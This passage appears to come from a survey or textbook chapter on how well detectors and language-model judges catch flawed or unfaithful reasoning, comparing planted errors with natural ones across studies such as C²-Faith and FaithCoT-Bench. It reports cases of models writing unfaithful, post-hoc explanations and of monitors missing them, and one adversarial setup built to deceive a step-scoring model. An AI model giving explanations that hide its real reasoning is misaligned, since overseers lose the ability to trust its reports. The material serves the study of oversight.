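It is often hard to tell whether a detector was trained on a given type of flaw. Schneider and colleagues' supervised detectors of altered feature scores were clearly trained on the types in their test. But when the detector is a general-purpose language model used as a judge, outsiders usually don't know what its training included.

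Researchers sometimes cite a detector's good results on planted flaws to justify using it to look for natural ones. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) studies models that look for security weaknesses in software. There were no labels for real reasoning errors, so the researchers tested their judge on errors they had inserted into valid reasoning, then used it to look for failures in real reasoning. This is sensible when nothing better is available, but results on inserted errors can't show how many real ones the judge missed.

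### One illogical step in a correct solution

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three judges on planted flaws. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each solution had 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13, and human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from what came before, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

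In one test, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions to measure false positives:

| Judge | Single step: detection rate | Single step: false positive rate | Whole solution: flagged as flawed | Whole solution: false positive rate | Whole solution: correct step identified |
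|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek detected the most flaws in the single-step test, but it also rejected nearly three times as many sound steps as o4-mini did. When given whole solutions, the judges reported errors in 40% to 55% of the originals. Some of these may be real mistakes that the labellers overlooked, but so many approved solutions are unlikely to contain one.

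The figures for flagged solutions also include cases where the judge flagged the wrong step. For o4-mini, these cases made up 26% of all the altered solutions. The judges tended to point too early, by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 steps, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. When they flagged an altered solution, the step they chose was within two steps of the flaw 76% to 81% of the time, so a person could still use their answer to decide where to start reading.

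Detection also depended on how the language model had rewritten the step. In the single-step test, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but 81% of moderate rewordings, of which there were only 37. The flawed steps it missed had fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. Judges may therefore do worse on explanations written mostly in prose, such as reasons for refusing a loan.

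These flaws may be easier to locate than natural ones, because Mittal and Arike left all the later steps unchanged. If a solution reads "subtract 19x" but continues as if 19x had been added, the judge can notice the contradiction. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, removed this clue by planting an error in a logical argument and recalculating every later step to agree with it. On 100 such arguments, Gemini 3.1 found the first bad step 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 33.3%. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a benchmark that leaves later steps unchanged may overstate how well judges can locate errors.

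### False alarms when flaws are rare

The single-step test had as many flawed steps as sound ones. In ordinary use, most steps are probably sound, which lowers a judge's precision:

precision = (share flawed × detection rate) ÷ [(share flawed × detection rate) + (share sound × false positive rate)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed. At the rates in the single-step test, DeepSeek would flag about 95 of them, along with 266 of the 900 sound steps, so its precision would be about 26%. The judge o4-mini would flag 92 flawed steps and 94 sound ones, for a precision of about 50%. Here is the precision of all three judges when flaws are more or less common:

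| Judge | 1% of steps flawed | 10% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3% | 26% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 50% | 90% |

False alarms also accumulate when a judge checks every step. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of rejecting each sound step, it would raise at least one false alarm on 76% of flawless 13-step solutions.

Mittal and Arike suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%, because the judges often missed different flaws. But if one judge's objection is enough to flag a step, the false positive rate would be at least DeepSeek's 29.6%, and could reach 51.4% if the judges never rejected the same sound step. If 10% of steps were flawed, precision would be between 17% and 27%. Requiring all three judges to agree would lower detection to 79.8% but raise precision to at least 46%.

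### Steps that are missing

An explanation can also be flawed because it leaves something out. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps from each solution and had the judges rate how complete the result was, from 0 to 4. In a typical 13-step solution, eight steps count as middle steps, so the smallest deletion removes one step and the largest removes six. These are the average ratings:

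| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges gave more generous ratings than the reference at every level. However, the reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which is also one of the judges. When it produced the reference, it had access to the original solution and the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike argue that this didn't give GPT-4.1 much of an advantage, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level.

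That doesn't show that the reference is right. A reader who knows which steps are missing may exaggerate their importance, and a competent reader can fill in some gaps without help. The small drop in ratings as more steps were removed is stronger evidence. DeepSeek's average was still 3.29 out of 4 with 70% of the middle steps removed.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were also the hardest type of error to detect for all six models it tested, which handle images and text. In a repeated test with five attempts on each explanation, every attempt caught every contradiction, but all five missed 58% of the omissions. Santano's judge, however, missed every contradictory transcript, so a good result on "contradictions" in one study may not apply to what another study calls contradictions.

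### Natural flaws that people have labelled

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning, with no planted errors, that four models wrote while answering 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two annotators decided whether each explanation was faithful. They worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, then checked each other's labels and discarded any they couldn't agree on. Under their instructions, reasoning with mistakes could still count as faithful. They looked for signs that the model had chosen its answer first and justified it afterwards, and for gaps, unexplained reversals or irrelevant steps in the reasoning. The most common sign was a skipped step. Agreement after this process was high, at 0.81 to 0.97 on a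 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the annotators had discussed their labels, these figures don't show how often two people would agree independently.

The number of unfaithful explanations depends on the version of the data. The counts in the original paper add up to 389 out of 1,183, while *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found 340 out of 1,304 in the released labels.

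Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods, including random guessing, against the labels. Five methods change something and check whether the answer changes. Answer tracing checks whether the answer becomes more likely as the reasoning proceeds, information gain measures how much the question helps predict the reasoning, and perplexity measures how predictable the text is. The last two use a judge, one to check each step for errors and the other to assess whether the whole explanation is faithful.

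The table gives average F1 scores across the models. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and a perfect score is 100. An asterisk marks methods that needed the model's probabilities, so their averages cover only Llama and Qwen.

| Method | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
| Perplexity* | 30 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| Adding mistakes | 40 | 46 | 52 | 41 |
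| Shuffling the answer options | 42 | 34 | 23 | 36 |
| Removing steps | 33 | 45 | 32 | 34 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 42 | 42 | 31 | 49 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 | 45 | 31 | 43 |
| Answer tracing* | 42 | 48 | 34 | 64 |
| Information gain* | 47 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| Judge, step by step | 53 | 55 | 57 | 54 |
| Judge, whole explanation | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 |

The whole-explanation judge did best overall. With only Llama and Qwen included, it even beat answer tracing in biology, averaging 74. Adding mistakes worked best in algebra, where later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect on questions that need specialised knowledge, but the averages only partly support this, since the whole-explanation judge scored lowest in algebra.

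Flagging every wrong answer without reading the reasoning would do better than most of these methods. In the released labels, 233 of the 340 unfaithful explanations came with wrong answers, as did 281 faithful ones, so this rule would have an F1 score of about 55. Users couldn't apply it, since they usually don't know which answers are wrong, but it shows that a detector could score fairly well by recognising difficult questions. The re-analysis also concludes that detection with automatic metrics fails when the model's answer is wrong.

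The whole-explanation judge averaged an F1 of 74 on Llama's explanations but 47 on Gemini's. Shen and colleagues suggest that more capable models write more convincing unfaithful explanations. Some of the difference may arise because F1 falls when flaws are rarer. A detector that catches 80% of flawed explanations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones would score 76 if 40% of explanations were flawed, but 55 if 15% were. Random guessing also scored lower on Gemini (23) than on Llama (40), which suggests that flaws were rarer in Gemini's explanations.

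### Can visible signs reveal hidden reasoning?

The annotators saw only the text, so their labels can miss unfaithful explanations. They would probably have accepted Claude's unfaithful account of carrying the 1, for example. They can also mark a faithful explanation as unfaithful, because a skipped step counts as a sign of unfaithfulness even when the model skipped the same step in its own reasoning.

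Some of the published labels are doubtful even by the benchmark's own criteria. In one example, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. Its response traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without an explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the word's origin. In another case, their reason was that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a guess about what happened inside it.

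The judge's instructions described the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions, so its success may show only that it reads explanations much as they did. Shen and colleagues accept that the text does not show the model's internal reasoning. They present the visible signs of unfaithfulness as a practical substitute, and leave open for later work whether these signs match the model's actual decision process.

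Methods that use a model's internal activity offer some support for the benchmark's labels. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace which internal features contribute to important words in each sentence. They use these traces to map how the sentences relate to one another, then make a second map from the model's internal representations of the written sentences. They treat a large difference between the maps as a sign of unfaithfulness. This method predicted the labels better than the existing methods they compared it with.

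*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also reports the best overall results on this benchmark and one other. It finds that how information develops inside the model as it reasons is a better guide than the text alone.

Because these methods work, the labels must be related to the model's internal activity, but that activity also contains information about much besides faithfulness. It may show that a question is difficult, as with Yuan and colleagues' classifier, and most of the unfaithful explanations in the released data come with wrong answers. A detector could therefore match the labels by detecting difficulty or incoherent writing. A better test would use explanations whose faithfulness the researchers know without judging the text.

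### Editing the model so that the answer is known

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* creates such explanations by changing what a model knows. Here are the steps, for the question "Is Rihanna a singer?":

1. Edit one copy of the model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both should now answer "no".
2. Write an explanation to match each edit: she is a researcher, or she is a lawyer.
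3. Give both explanations to a faithfulness metric, together with the first copy of the model.
4. Check whether the metric gives a higher score to "researcher", which is the faithful explanation for that copy.

A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation as better. Choosing at random would give 50%. Other tasks involved analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. In one counting question, the edited model treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so the number of fruits stays the same but the reason for it changes.

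The researchers tested each metric on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One of the metrics, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Here are the metrics in order of their average across the eight results:

| Metric | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 56% | 32% and 94% |
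| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 55% | 51% and 61% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55% | 35% and 90% |
| Adding mistakes | 51% | 41% and 60% |
| Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis | 49% | 27% and 82% |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 46% | 29% and 75% |
| Simulatability | 2% | 0.5% and 8% |
| Inserting a word into the question | 0% | 0% and 0% |

The last two results are low because those metrics' scores are too coarse to separate the two explanations, not because they rate the unfaithful one higher. The explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The other metrics used the change in the answer's probability. When the adding-mistakes metric used yes-or-no scoring instead, its result fell from 49% to 7% on Qwen's fact-checking questions.

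The ranking of the top detectors is also uncertain, because some of the edits may have failed. If an edit works, the model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time for analogies, where the edits contradicted widely known facts about capital cities. Both of CC-SHAP's extreme results came from the analogies. Without that task, paraphrasing ranks first with 56%, and CC-SHAP's score for reasoning before the answer falls to 54%.

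In the main tests, the "edit" was a new fact in the prompt, and the researchers supplied the explanations. Scores were lower but followed a similar pattern when the researchers changed the model's parameters instead, or when they used explanations the model had written. Larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently do better.

Adding mistakes, cutting the reasoning short and paraphrasing are therefore weak on two very different tests, which is more convincing than either result alone. The study didn't test judges, the method that did best on FaithCoT-Bench, but a judge that sees only the text would probably do no better than guessing here. "She is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" are equally coherent reasons for answering "no", and nothing in the wording shows which copy of the model is in use.

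### Types of error that were missing from training

The most direct way to test a detector on unseen types of flaw is to leave whole types out of its training. *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) did this with explanations of physical scenes, which state the initial situation, what changes and what results. Bourigault made 3,200 pairs, each with a valid explanation and a copy containing one error, such as a reversed force, a wrong unit or events in the wrong order. Bourigault then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer the valid explanation, using some types of error and leaving out others.

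After training, the model chose the valid explanation in 84% of pairs with flaw types seen in training and 79% of pairs with unseen types. It had scored 58% on the unseen types before training, so what it learned applied beyond its training examples. Accuracy was 71% when the flawed explanations were ones the original model had produced itself. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing was about 15% smaller on unseen types than on seen types, and 38% smaller on the original model's own errors.

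Bourigault suggests that natural errors are harder to detect because they can be ambiguous or involve several steps. The unseen types may also have been easier or harder to spot than the seen ones. Strength ratings like those of Le and colleagues could help show whether they were. These figures aren't detection rates, because choosing between two explanations is easier than judging one alone.

Testing detectors on one type of error can also lead someone to choose the wrong detector for another type. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) studied models that check statements about videos. Choosing a model by its score on false denials that an event happened lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on a different type of error, the one the tested video-describing model made most often.

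### Training on planted errors and testing on natural ones

A detector can fail on natural errors even when its training included the same errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models to solve four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

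The researchers then gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether they recognised it. The natural errors came from versions of the same models that had trained only on correct solutions. These are some of the recognition rates:

| Model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
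| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Unfamiliar errors don't explain the drop in multiplication. For each of 100 natural errors, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted ones at the same point in the solution. At least one planted error exactly matched the natural one in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The drop may occur because a model's own errors appear where its calculation tends to go wrong, and the same weakness can affect its check, whereas planted errors can appear anywhere. When Qwen recognised a natural multiplication error, it often failed to correct it and sometimes repeated the wrong step.

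Wu and colleagues also considered whether checking a multiplication is as hard as doing it. That could be at most part of the explanation, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen's recognition of Sudoku errors fell the most. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the test didn't measure how often they flagged correct steps as wrong.

The evidence is less clear for process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. Chi and Wang trained one on their planted logical errors and tested it on natural errors in mathematics. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000, which is still low. Chi and Wang don't report how well the trained model detected planted errors, so the size of any drop from planted to natural errors is unknown. The change from logic to mathematics could also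 account for much of the difficulty.

Detectors may transfer better when the errors they train on are not planted. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used formal verification tools to label errors in reasoning about logic and theorem proving. On average, step-scoring models trained on these labels did better than baseline models on reasoning in ordinary language.

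In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to produce errors that would deceive a step-scoring model, while training the step-scoring model to catch them. Using the step-scoring model to help select solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar tasks. Neither result measures how much detection drops from planted errors to natural ones.

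The evidence on this drop is limited. Bourigault's study is the only one here that reports results for seen, unseen and natural errors together, and it trained a single model. Accuracy was lower on natural errors in both studies that allow a comparison, but the drop ranged from 13 to 86 percentage points, so neither study gives a reliable estimate for other detectors.

### Estimating flaws that nobody has labelled

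Once a detector is in use, the explanations it checks have no labels. People can review the ones it flags, but this measures only its precision. To estimate its detection rate, they also need to review a random sample of the ones it passed, preferably without knowing which explanations the detector flagged.

Suppose the bank's detector flags 100 of 1,000 loan explanations, and reviewers confirm flaws in 60 of them. They then read 90 of the other 900 and find flaws in 3. This suggests that the detector missed about 30 flaws in total, so its detection rate is about 60/90, or 67%. But 3 is a small number to extrapolate from. The detector could plausibly have missed anywhere from 6 to 85 flaws, which puts the detection rate between 41% and 91%. Reading more of the unflagged explanations would narrow this range, but it wouldn't help with flaws that reviewers can't see, such as a postcode that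 influenced the decision without appearing in the explanation.
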